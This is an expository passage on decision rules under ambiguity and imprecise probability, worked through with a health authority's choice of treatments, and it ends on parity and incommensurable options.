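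The rules also differ in how they split patients between A and C. Maximin expected utility assigns everyone to A, and the weighted rule assigns everyone to the same treatment unless A and C tie. The smooth rule with φ(x) = −exp(−x/5) assigns about 12% of patients to C, because giving C to a small share raises average welfare by more than the rule's penalty for the added ambiguity. Minimax regret assigns 54% to C.

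Klibanoff and colleagues emphasise that their rule separates a person's beliefs, represented by μ, from how they feel about not knowing the odds, represented by φ. A large trial would change the authority's μ but not its φ. The economist Larry Epstein disputed this interpretation in 2010 with thought experiments based on Ellsberg's. Klibanoff and colleagues concluded in their reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, that the rule handles those cases without difficulty.

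A more basic problem is that the rule requires probabilities of probabilities. A bet on the number of black balls in Ellsberg's urn could be settled by opening the urn and counting, but nobody could settle a bet on whether p was 0.2 or 0.7, because C's developers are simply right or wrong. The 2005 derivation relied on preferences between bets on the probabilities themselves. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the rule from ordinary choices instead. They study someone who believes that data could reveal the true probabilities, which suits repeated draws from an urn better than a single theory about a disease. An authority that cannot say which values of p are plausible may also be unable to weight them.

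### Choquet expected utility

*Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler, 1989) represents ambiguity with a single function, called a capacity, instead of a set of probabilities. The capacity v gives each event a weight between 0 and 1. An event never has less weight than any part of it, but the weights of separate events need not add up to the weight of their combination.

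The rule for using a capacity has the same form as Buchak's, with v in place of the risk function. With outcomes in order from worst to best,

CEU = u(x₁) + Σ v(xᵢ or better) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summing from i = 2 to n.

This is called Choquet expected utility, after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. Suppose the authority weights each state by its lowest probability, 0.2 for the favourable state and 0.3 for the unfavourable one. The weights add up to 0.5, and the rule in effect assigns the missing 0.5 to whichever state is worse for the action being scored. C scores −4 + 0.2 × 14 = −1.2. Its reverse, treatment R, gives −4 in the favourable state and 10 in the unfavourable one, so it scores −4 + 0.3 × 14 = 0.2. Maximin expected utility gives the same scores.

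The two rules agree whenever the capacity is convex and the set contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least its weight. A capacity is convex if, for any two events E and F,

v(E) + v(F) ≤ v(E and F) + v(E or F).

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) point out in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that the rules differ in general. A person's set of probabilities may be smaller than the set corresponding to the capacity, and the lowest probabilities in a set do not always form a convex capacity.

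For example, suppose the authority knows that if C does harm, it is equally likely to damage the liver or the heart. A bet pays 10 if C damages the liver, loses 10 if it damages the heart, and pays nothing if C works. Its expected value is zero whatever p is, so it scores zero under maximin expected utility. The lowest probability of liver damage is 0.15, and the lowest probability that C either works or damages the liver is 0.6, so the bet's Choquet score is −10 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 = −2.5. This score is below zero because the weights include only the lowest probability of each event, which leaves out the fact that the two kinds of damage are equally likely.

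A Choquet capacity can also express a liking for ambiguity. If it is not convex, the person may prefer some bets with unknown odds.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

The main argument for maximin expected utility is a theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989. They assume that people can mix actions, for instance by tossing a coin to decide between them. When the welfare numbers are utilities, giving each treatment to half the patients has the same value as tossing a coin between the treatments.

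Four of their six axioms are standard:

- The person can rank every pair of actions, and the rankings are transitive.
- Small enough changes in a mixture do not reverse a strict preference.
- An action that is at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high.
- The person is not indifferent between all actions.

Their fifth axiom, uncertainty aversion, expresses a preference for hedging. Like Milnor's convexity condition, it requires any mixture of two equally good actions to be at least as good as either. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Someone may find a bet on red and a bet on black equally unattractive. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so the mixture removes the ambiguity.

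The authority can do the same if R is available. Under maximin expected utility, C is worth −1.2 and R is worth 0.2, and both rank below A. But giving half the patients C and half R yields an average of 3 in either state, which ranks above A.

A partial hedge also helps. In an example from Utkin and Augustin, one action gives 6, 3 and 1 in three states, and another gives 2, 7 and 4. An expert thinks the third state has a probability of at most 0.3 and is no more likely than the first. The actions' lower expected values are 3 and 2, respectively. Choosing the first action with a probability of 5/8 and the second with 3/8 raises the lower expected value to 3.79. Finding this value requires checking only the four corners of the set of probabilities, because an expected value always reaches its minimum at a corner.

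The remaining axiom weakens the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Under full independence, if A is better than C, a half-and-half mixture of A and any third action is better than the same mixture of C and that action. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has the same result in every state.

The authority's choices show why. It prefers A to C, but the lower expected value is 1.1 for half A and half R and 3 for half C and half R, so it prefers the second mixture. Full independence would forbid this reversal. Doing nothing is a constant action, so it cannot serve as a hedge. Mixing each treatment equally with doing nothing only halves its score, to 1 for A and −0.6 for C, and the order stays the same.

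Schmeidler's axiom for Choquet expected utility is stronger. It requires independence whenever no two of the three actions involved rank any pair of states in opposite orders. Constant actions always meet this condition, and some other actions do too.

In 1961, Howard Raiffa objected to Ellsberg's choices with an argument that relies on full independence. Someone who prefers f₁ to f₂ and f₄ to f₃ should also prefer a coin toss between f₁ and f₄ to one between f₂ and f₃. But the two coin tosses are equivalent, since each gives an even chance of $100 whichever ball is drawn. Gilboa and Schmeidler would answer that f₂ and f₃ hedge each other. Whichever colour is drawn, one of them wins, so a coin toss between them is worth more than the average of their separate scores.

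### What the theorem justifies

Under the theorem, a person's preferences meet the six axioms if and only if the person ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities, which those preferences determine. Someone who finds the axioms convincing therefore has a reason to use the rule. But the axioms do not settle which probabilities to include. An authority that ignored the trials and assumed that p was between 0.01 and 0.02 could meet all six.

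Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a representation theorem redescribes behaviour and does not explain it. In particular, the set in the formula may leave out some probabilities that the person thinks are reasonable. For example, an authority that thought p could be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.825, and put a weight of 1/6 on the upper expected value, would rank all treatments with two possible outcomes exactly as maximin expected utility does with p between 0.2 and 0.7.

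The set may also be too wide. Suppose the authority knew that p was exactly 0.45 and followed Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². In choices that depend only on whether C's developers are right, it would act as if p ranged from 0.2025 to 0.6975. Its risk aversion would look like ambiguity aversion in its choices about C. Offering it bets on a fair coin would distinguish the two, since it would be cautious about those too.

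This matters less to an authority deciding how to choose than to an economist trying to infer its beliefs. The authority can start with the range that the trials support and then apply the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for this use, suggesting that their axioms support Wald's minimax criterion when the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. The authority still has to justify how it derives the set from the evidence, because the axioms do not justify that step.

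Some critics reject the axioms themselves. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information. Nehring agrees that the usual theories do not show these choices to be a rational response to ambiguity. He would keep the full independence axiom and drop the requirement to rank every pair of actions. On his view, an authority that cannot tell whether C is better than A has no preference between them, and maximin expected utility ranks them only by adding an aversion to ambiguity that the evidence does not require.

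The weighted rule long lacked a comparable foundation. Hartmann (2023), in *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences*, gave the first set of axioms that covers every weight except one half. In a draft of the paper, Hartmann (2021) explains that the proof pairs each person who follows the rule with a "pessimistic twin", who has the same utilities and the same set of probabilities but puts all the weight on the lower value. Because the axioms allow any weight other than one half, the authority cannot use them to decide whether its α should be above 0.457.

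### How wide to draw the set

The authority's choice can depend on which probabilities it includes:

| Range for p | Maximin expected utility | Weighted rule chooses C if α is above | Best guess of 0.5: chooses C if confidence is above | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.7 | A | 0.55 | 0.82 | A |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | A | 0.46 | 0.76 | C |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | A | 0.39 | 0.52 | C |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | C | Any weight | Any confidence | C |

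Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.2 to 0.1 switches minimax regret from C to A. One trial with pessimistic results could cause this switch, even if the authority had little confidence in it. Maximin expected utility is less sensitive here only because it already chooses A whenever the range includes a value below 3/7.

That insensitivity can be a serious flaw. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.99. C's expected welfare then ranges from 1.88 to 9.86, but maximin expected utility still selects A for its sure 2. Choosing A avoids a possible shortfall of 0.12 but gives up a possible gain of 7.86. Because the rule ignores the top of the range, evidence that C might be even better would not change the choice.

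Nehring argues that the rule, which people sometimes call paranoid, does not require anyone to believe the worst. The authority evaluates C at p = 0.2 and R at p = 0.7, and it cannot believe both. But he thinks the complaint about the rule's choices is fair, since letting one extreme probability decide is not a robust way to choose. His defence therefore does not answer the objection raised by the example with 0.42 and 0.99.

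Nehring also notes that people have trouble saying where their range of reasonable probabilities ends. He suggests treating the range as provisional and comparing the choices that different ranges lead to before settling on one. The authority would report that its choice under maximin expected utility changes at a lower limit of 3/7. It could then ask whether the trials rule out all probabilities below 3/7, which is easier than defending the exact figure of 0.2. But if the authority picks the range to get the choice it already wanted, the rule gives no guidance.

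### Giving some probabilities more weight

In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed another response, in which people rate how reliable each probability distribution in the set is, discard those below a chosen threshold, and apply maximin expected utility to the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their idea with three tennis matches. In the first, a bettor knows both players well and knows they are evenly matched. In the second, she knows nothing about either player. In the third, she knows that one player is much better but not which one. She might give each player an even chance in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first. In that match, only probabilities close to one half are reliable. In the other two, she cannot exclude a probability close to zero for the player she backs.

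If the authority's only evidence for values of p below 0.3 is one badly run trial, it could discard those values. C would then count as known to help but would still rank below A. To choose C, the authority would have to discard all values up to 3/7. The decision therefore depends on the threshold, as it did before on the edge of the set, and a small change in the threshold can still reverse it.

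A gradual penalty avoids this sharp boundary. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 2006 that each distribution have a cost c(p), which is higher the less plausible it is:

Score(a) = the minimum of EU(a) at p + c(p), over all p.

Suppose the authority finds p = 0.5 most plausible and sets c(p) = 100 × (p − 0.5)². The sum of C's expected welfare and c(p) is lowest at p = 0.43, which gives C a score of 2.02 + 0.49 = 2.51. The authority would choose C. At p = 0.2, c(p) is 9, so that value no longer determines C's score. But C would score below A if the multiplier were below 49 instead of 100, and the trials do not determine the multiplier. Dominitz and Manski's degrees of membership play a similar role in minimax regret and are equally hard to set.

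In 2008, Thibault Gajdos and colleagues proposed shrinking the set of probabilities towards its centre by an amount that depends on the person's aversion to ambiguity. If β is the fraction of the original width that remains, C scores 2.3 − 3.5β and beats A only if β is below 0.086. Their rule is the best-guess rule with the midpoint as the guess. Nehring objects that a set of probabilities has no neutral centre. If an authority that knew nothing about p counted liver damage and heart damage separately, the centre would move from 1/2 to 1/3, just as it would under equal probabilities.

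All these methods improve on a rule that gives an implausible probability as much influence as a plausible one. They also require more information, and an authority with reliable weights for every value of p would almost have a single probability. They suit an authority that can say roughly which values the evidence supports best, but are of little use if it knows only the lowest and highest possible values.

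### A test with learning agents

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, gives a worst-case rule for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. It divides uncertainty into a part the agent averages over, as a Bayesian would, and a part for which it has no probabilities. The agent then chooses the course of action whose worst-case expected value is highest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests the first working agent of this kind, a program that learns by trial and error to make simple repeated choices.

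In one experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent chose between two arms of a gambling machine. The first paid a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change the probabilities at every step, so past results did not help predict later ones. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret, or shortfall from the better arm's average reward, could be at most 0.3 per step, when the first arm's probability was 0.7 and the second's was 0.4. The regret of an agent that always chose the first arm could be as high as 0.5 per step.

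Each comparison agent was a Bayesian certain of one corner of the allowed range, and some chose the first arm. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian who spread its belief evenly over the range would also have chosen the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen prior can lead to a bad choice, but it doesn't show that averaging is worse than looking at the worst case.

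In another experiment, the agents also had to learn which of two arms paid off with a probability of 0.7 and which with 0.3. The better-paying arm occasionally caused a loss of 1,000 in a risky world, but never in a safe one. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents did, and they either chose the arm with the highest expected reward (greedy) or used Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

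| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
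| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents that assigned a very low probability to a risky world when it was almost certain. It did no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world costs 0.4, so it chose that arm 99 times.

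The Bayesians' error was also extreme. The regrets in risky worlds fit a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm, or an average loss of 9.6 per pull. If so, a Bayesian who knew which arm gave rewards more often should avoid that arm whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. Even a prior of 10%, though far too low in the mostly risky setting, would have favoured caution.

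The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only choices that do not affect later situations. Its regret also grows in proportion to the number of steps. The size of the trade-off is the useful result for the health authority. The worst-case rule protected the agent from a disastrous prior without requiring a good one, but the agent missed nearly all of the available gain when the danger was rare.

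## Rules that permit several actions

Every rule that ranks A against C has to add something to the evidence, such as a weight on the best case or a degree of confidence in one guess about p. Other rules add much less. They exclude only the actions that the evidence counts against, so the authority may have several permitted treatments and no ranking among them.

### Three tests

Three tests of this kind are common. They use the set of probabilities consistent with the evidence, here every p from 0.2 to 0.7, and the expected utility EU_p(a) of action a at each p.

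- Interval dominance excludes a if some available action b does better at its worst than a does at its best: the minimum of EU_p(b) is greater than the maximum of EU_p(a).
- Maximality excludes a if some available action b does better at every probability: EU_p(b) > EU_p(a) for all p in the set.
- E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") excludes a unless it is best at one or more probabilities: for at least one p in the set, EU_p(a) ≥ EU_p(b) for every available action b.

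The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility as a rule for sets of probabilities in 1974. Peter Walley is the main advocate of maximality.

Each test is at least as strict as the one before it. If b's lowest value is above a's highest, then b beats a at every probability, so maximality excludes everything that interval dominance does. If b beats a at every probability, then a is never best, so E-admissibility excludes everything that maximality does.

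A and C pass all three tests, because A is best when p is below 3/7 and C is best when p is above it. Two more treatments, D and K, show how the tests differ. D gives 3.5 in the favourable state and 0.5 in the unfavourable one, while K gives 3.6 and −0.1. This D is different from the one that illustrated minimax regret.

| Action | Outcomes | Expected welfare | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
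|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| C | 10, −4 | −1.2 to 5.8 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| D | 3.5, 0.5 | 1.1 to 2.6 | Permitted | Permitted | Excluded |
| K | 3.6, −0.1 | 0.64 to 2.49 | Permitted | Excluded | Excluded |
| N | 0, 0 | 0 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| B | −1, −2 | −1.8 to −1.3 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

### Overlapping ranges

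D has higher expected welfare than K at every probability the evidence allows, even though their ranges overlap almost completely. D's expected welfare is 0.5 + 3p and K's is 3.7p − 0.1, so D is ahead by 0.6 − 0.7p, which falls from 0.46 at p = 0.2 to 0.11 at p = 0.7. An official who saw only the two ranges would probably call the comparison open.

The ranges overlap only because K at a high p does better than D at a low p. Both treatments face the same p, so this comparison is irrelevant. The authority should subtract one treatment's expected value from the other's at each value of p and look at the range of the differences. Ordinary dominance would not have excluded K, which does slightly better than D in the favourable state and would be the better treatment if p were above 6/7.

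When two actions' ranges do not overlap, the lower one can be ruled out, so interval dominance is useful as a first screen. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that it needs only two calculations per action, whereas maximality compares every action with every other. For a hundred actions, that is 200 calculations instead of 9,900. Any action the screen removes would also fail the stricter tests.

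### Actions that are never best

D beats A when p is above 0.5 and beats C when p is below about 0.41, so neither A nor C is better than D throughout the range. But C beats D wherever D beats A, so D is never the best treatment.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, use a committee of experts to explain the difference between E-admissible and maximal actions. An action is E-admissible if one expert thinks it is the best. It is maximal if, for each rival, some expert prefers it to that rival, possibly a different expert each time. An expert who puts p at 0.6 prefers D to A, and one who puts it at 0.3 prefers D to C, but no expert prefers D to both. Jansen and his co-authors suggest a compromise that limits how far apart the experts can be. D would pass this test if their values of p could differ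 by about 0.09.

Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that a rule should not rely on comparing actions two at a time. In their example, one bet pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third option pays 0.4 in both. The first state's probability is known only to be between 0.25 and 0.75. Neither bet beats the sure 0.4 throughout that range, so maximality permits all three options. But at any probability, one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the sure 0.4 is never the best option. Comparing it with each bet separately does not reveal this, and maximin expected utility even selects the sure 0.4.

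Troffaes compares the rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Strictest test it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality |
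| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

None of the six bets dominates another in the ordinary sense. Bet 6 is like K, since bet 1 is better at every allowed probability. Bet 5 is like D, since at every allowed probability either bet 2 or bet 3 is better, but neither is better across the whole range. Maximin expected utility selects bet 5 because its minimum expected utility is the highest.

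Troffaes argues for excluding bet 5 because choosing bet 2 with a probability of 20% and bet 3 with a probability of 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is better than bet 5's sure 2.35. The same argument excludes D. Giving C to a fifth of patients and A to the rest yields an average of 3.6 in the favourable state and 0.8 in the unfavourable one, which is better than D in both.

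Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility agree whenever people can mix actions freely and the set of probabilities includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues show that the boundary matters by constructing a set that lacks part of it. One action is not best at any probability in the set, although no mixture of the other actions beats it at every probability. Adding a single boundary point where the action ties for best makes it E-admissible, while maximality permits it with or without that point. The authority's range includes both of its ends, so the disagreement about D matters only if the authority cannot mix treatments.

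Levi thinks that people usually cannot. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi, 1999), he defends E-admissibility without relying on mixtures. In one of his examples, a person may take either of two gambles on a hypothesis or refuse both, and the hypothesis could have any probability from 0 to 1. The first gamble wins $55 if the hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. The first has a positive expected value when the probability is above 0.45, and the second when it is below 0.55, so refusing is never best. If each gamble instead wins $45 or loses $55, refusing is best between 0.45 and 0.55.

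E-admissibility rules out refusing in the first version but permits it in the second. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because no option ranks above another. Levi objects that maximality ignores information about how much the person stands to win or lose. He adds that even someone who believes there is a single correct probability, but can't identify it, should see that refusing is wrong in the first version.

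This is a good argument, but being "never best" is not always a defect. Savage's cook can break the doubtful egg into a saucer. Using the bowl would be better if the egg is good, and throwing the egg away would be better if it is rotten, yet the saucer may be the sensible choice. Levi could answer that the saucer is best on average at some probability of the egg being rotten. D is not best at any allowed p, so averaging over those values cannot support it either.

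Someone who dislikes ambiguity may still want a sure option. Suppose the authority can choose among A, C and treatment R, which reverses C's outcomes. At every p, either C or R is worth at least 3, so A is not E-admissible. If the authority can split patients equally between C and R, it should, since that guarantees an average of 3. If everyone must receive the same treatment, E-admissibility requires the authority to give up a sure 2 and gamble on C or R. Maximality permits A, which seems more reasonable in this case.

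*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives one set of axioms that only E-admissibility satisfies and another that only maximality satisfies, so axioms do not settle the disagreement between the two rules.

### Choosing among the survivors

The authority still has to give its patients some treatment. A and C both pass each of the two stricter tests, and neither test gives a reason to prefer one to the other.

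Levi allows a second stage, in which the person picks the safest of the E-admissible actions. "Safest" can mean having the highest lower expected value or the best worst-case outcome, and the authority would choose A under either definition. He doesn't require this stage, and thinks people could use other secondary aims instead of safety. For example, the authority might reasonably prefer the treatment that is cheaper or easier to stop.

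The two-stage rule often selects the same action as maximin expected utility, but not always. Among Troffaes's six bets, maximin expected utility selects bet 5, but the two-stage rule selects bet 3, whose lower value is 2.28, because bet 5 fails the first stage. Levi insists that this use of safety is not pessimism about the probabilities, because the person turns to safety as a further aim only after using everything they believe about the probabilities to find the E-admissible actions.

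The order of the stages can produce odd reversals. In a choice between A and R, both are E-admissible and A is safer, so the authority chooses A. When C becomes available, A is no longer E-admissible and R is safer than C, so the authority switches to R. Adding C, which the authority doesn't choose, therefore leads it to give up a sure benefit for a treatment that could do harm. Levi accepts such reversals because he does not think choices reveal an overall ranking when the probabilities are indeterminate. Minimax regret depends similarly on unchosen actions, and a health authority would have trouble defending this dependence in public under either rule.

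Another way to settle the matter is to stay put. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory in which a person prefers one action to another only if it is better at every probability in the set. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) gives the condition for a to be at least as good as b as

the minimum of [EU_p(a) − EU_p(b)] over all p in the set ≥ 0.

These preferences are transitive but leave many pairs unranked. Replacing the minimum with a maximum makes one action at least as good as another if it does at least as well at even one probability. This rule ranks every pair but is not transitive. N is at least as good as C because of p = 0.2, and C is at least as good as A because of p = 0.7, but N is worse than A at every p.

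Bewley added an inertia assumption, under which people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better at every probability in the range. Suppose patients currently receive no treatment (N) and C is the only alternative. C is worse than N at the lowest values of p in the range, so the authority keeps N. If better trials ruled out every p below 0.3, C would count as known to help and the authority would adopt it.

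*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that inertia keeps a series of choices consistent by preventing switches between unranked actions. Without it, an authority that gives A could switch to C, since the two are unranked, and later switch from C to N for the same reason, even though N is worse than A at every probability.

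The paper defends inertia as a form of caution, since a person who cannot tell whether a change would help has little reason to make it. This argument is persuasive when the change itself would be expensive or disruptive, but otherwise inertia gives the starting point too much influence. An authority that already gives C would keep giving it even if the only alternative was N, while an authority that has the same evidence but currently gives nothing would refuse C. Under maximin expected utility, both would choose N.

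The rule also fails to select a single action when several alternatives beat the status quo. A, D and K are all better than N at every p. D beats K, which eliminates K, but the rule does not rank A against D. The authority adopts whichever of the two becomes available first and keeps it when the other arrives. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* mentions some ways of deciding, from planning for later decisions to picking a midpoint, but Bewley's theory does not determine which to use.

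The authority could also pick at random, although A and C are not tied. Improving A slightly, from 2 to 2.1, would break a tie, but here it would leave both treatments permitted. A random choice is easy to accept when little is at stake, but patients could fairly ask why a national treatment policy was chosen this way without anyone looking for a better reason.

Jansen and colleagues offer one such reason by measuring how much of the set favours each survivor. C is best from p = 3/7 to 0.7, a width of about 0.27, and A is best from 0.2 to 3/7, about 0.23, so the measure favours C. But a wider stretch of probabilities is not necessarily more plausible. For two treatments like these, the measure favours C when the midpoint of the range is above 3/7. It therefore agrees with minimax regret and is just as sensitive to where the range ends.

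If the authority can get more evidence, doing so is often the best response. As the set of probabilities shrinks, each of the three tests permits either the same actions or fewer. If a trial narrowed the range for p to 0.45–0.55, C would be the only treatment to pass any of them. If it narrowed the range only to 0.3–0.6, both A and C would remain, since 3/7 lies inside that range. The authority can give patients A while it waits, so they lose at most 3.8 units of expected welfare from the delay, which is the loss if p is 0.7.

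### Do these rules permit too much?

The main objection to permissive rules is that they give little help when people most need it. A participant in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* argues that maximality permits almost every action once a set of probabilities is wide enough to express real ignorance. Andreas Mogensen's work on charitable giving, where nobody can estimate the distant effects, provides a prominent example.

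According to the reply in the same discussion, people should first decide what to believe by looking at the evidence, and only then find out how much guidance it gives. The objection reverses this order. Narrowing the set because a wide one gives no answer would mean inventing knowledge in order to act on it. Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live may be disturbed that nearly every action is permitted, but according to the reply, that is because the goal is so ambitious.

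Wanting guidance is indeed not evidence about p. And the rules do give guidance with a moderate range, since E-admissibility excludes four of the six actions in the authority's table. But the reply does not show that a rule can stop at excluding actions. The authority must eventually choose between A and C, and what happens to patients depends on how it chooses, whether by safety, inertia or a coin toss.

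The critic in that discussion also prefers expected utility because theorems support it. They show that, under certain conditions, a policy that does not maximise expected utility for any probability is worse than one that does so for some probability. The reply is that the theorems do not identify the probability. In a single choice, they would allow both A, which is best at p = 0.3, and C, which is best at p = 0.6. They count against D, and so more against maximality than against E-admissibility.

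The permissive rules also do not expose people to a guaranteed loss. Schervish and colleagues consider someone who accepts a bet only when the rule excludes refusing it. Each accepted bet then has a positive expected value at every probability in the set. Any combination of these bets does too, so it cannot lose in every state. Adam Elga's bets, which test whether a person will pass up a guaranteed gain, are a harder problem for these rules.

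There is also disagreement about what it means to permit an action. Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* treats a set of probabilities as some philosophers treat vague words. An action is definitely permissible if it is permissible under every probability in the set, definitely impermissible if it is permissible under none, and otherwise its permissibility is indeterminate. D is then definitely impermissible, and it is unsettled which of A and C the authority may choose. This describes thin evidence more faithfully than calling both treatments acceptable, but it is even less help to an official who has to decide.

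*A note against the maximality rule* raises a different objection, that only the two extreme probabilities in a range affect the result, although the point of using a range is to take every value in it seriously. Its example is the choice between supporting a pause in AI development, opposing one and doing neither, when the probability that a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe is between 0.45 and 0.65. Supporting a pause looks best at 0.65 and worst at 0.45, so the essay concludes that maximality permits all three options.

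The objection is correct for maximality in two-state problems like this one, because an action that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it everywhere in between. It does not hold for E-admissibility. In the second version of Levi's gambles, refusing is best only in the middle of the range, so someone who checked only the ends would wrongly exclude it.

However, E-admissibility does not depend on how much of the range supports an action, or on how much better the action is there. When p can be anything from 0.42 to 0.99, C is better across almost the whole range, yet maximin expected utility requires A. The permissive rules allow both. An authority that thinks C is clearly better needs a further consideration, such as a judgement that values of p near 0.42 are less plausible than the rest, or a concern for how much benefit patients could miss.

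## When the outcome's value or nature is itself unsettled

So far, the authority's choices have been hard because it lacked evidence. Under indeterminacy, a choice stays hard even with complete evidence, because no fact settles which outcome is better, or even which outcome an action leads to.

One example was a version of C that lengthens life but dulls memory. Suppose patients who get A die sooner but keep their memory, and the authority finds neither treatment better.

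### A test for equality

If neither of two options is better, they might be equally good. The usual way to check is to improve one of them slightly, because any small advantage breaks a tie. A donor who doesn't mind which card to use should choose Visa over Mastercard if Visa adds 0.5% to the donation. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) describe a choice that a small improvement does not settle. Patricia could become an artist, with creative freedom, or a banker, with security and travel. Neither life seems better for her, and adding $1,000 to either salary would not change that.

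If two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. An extra $1,000 makes the banker's life better, but not better than the artist's life, so the original two lives are not equally good. By the same reasoning, the authority's treatments are not equally good if an extra week of life from C would leave the authority just as undecided.

Philosophers often call such options incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure, but Chang (2013) warns in *Incommensurability (and incomparability)* that the word covers a mix of loosely related ideas. There are at least four explanations of such cases.

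One possibility is that a ranking exists and Patricia doesn't know it. If so, the test proves little, because an extra $1,000 won't help someone who can't tell how two careers compare. Lederman replies in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that some people sometimes wouldn't uncover a preference even with more thought or years of psychoanalysis.

Another explanation is vagueness. On John Broome's view, "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. J. Robert G. Williams illustrates this in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* with a box of goods that could go to an arts charity, where it would do 20 units of good for the arts, or to a homeless charity, where it would relieve 25 units of suffering. The weight on the arts is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest of the weight goes to suffering. The arts charity scores 8 against the homeless charity's 15 if the weight on the arts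 is 0.4, and 12 against 10 if it is 0.6. Adding a point to the arts charity's score still leaves it behind at 0.4 and ahead at 0.6, so the small improvement doesn't settle which option is better.

The options could also be incomparable, as Joseph Raz argued, so that no comparison between them holds. Or they could be on a par. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that parity is a fourth way for things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. One of her examples compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving.

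Her case against incomparability, the Chaining Argument, starts with a wretched career in skydiving, which is clearly worse than a good one in accounting, so the two are comparable. If the skydiving career improves in many tiny steps until it is good, no single step seems able to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the two good careers must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". The same reasoning would show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap. The objection is strong because the argument needs a long chain of steps, each only nearly certain.

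For a single choice, the authority may give either treatment under vagueness, incomparability or parity, so it needn't decide which of the three applies. But if there is a hidden ranking, it could weigh how likely each treatment is to be better.

### Hare's boxes

The disagreement matters more once chance is involved. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a problem about people who have no preference between two options and still have none when either is slightly improved. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* presents it with a skiing holiday and a beach holiday. The person prefers neither, even when one comes with an extra dollar. A fair coin toss has determined which holiday voucher is in which of two closed boxes, and someone has then added a dollar to the larger box.

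| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $1 | Beach + $1 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

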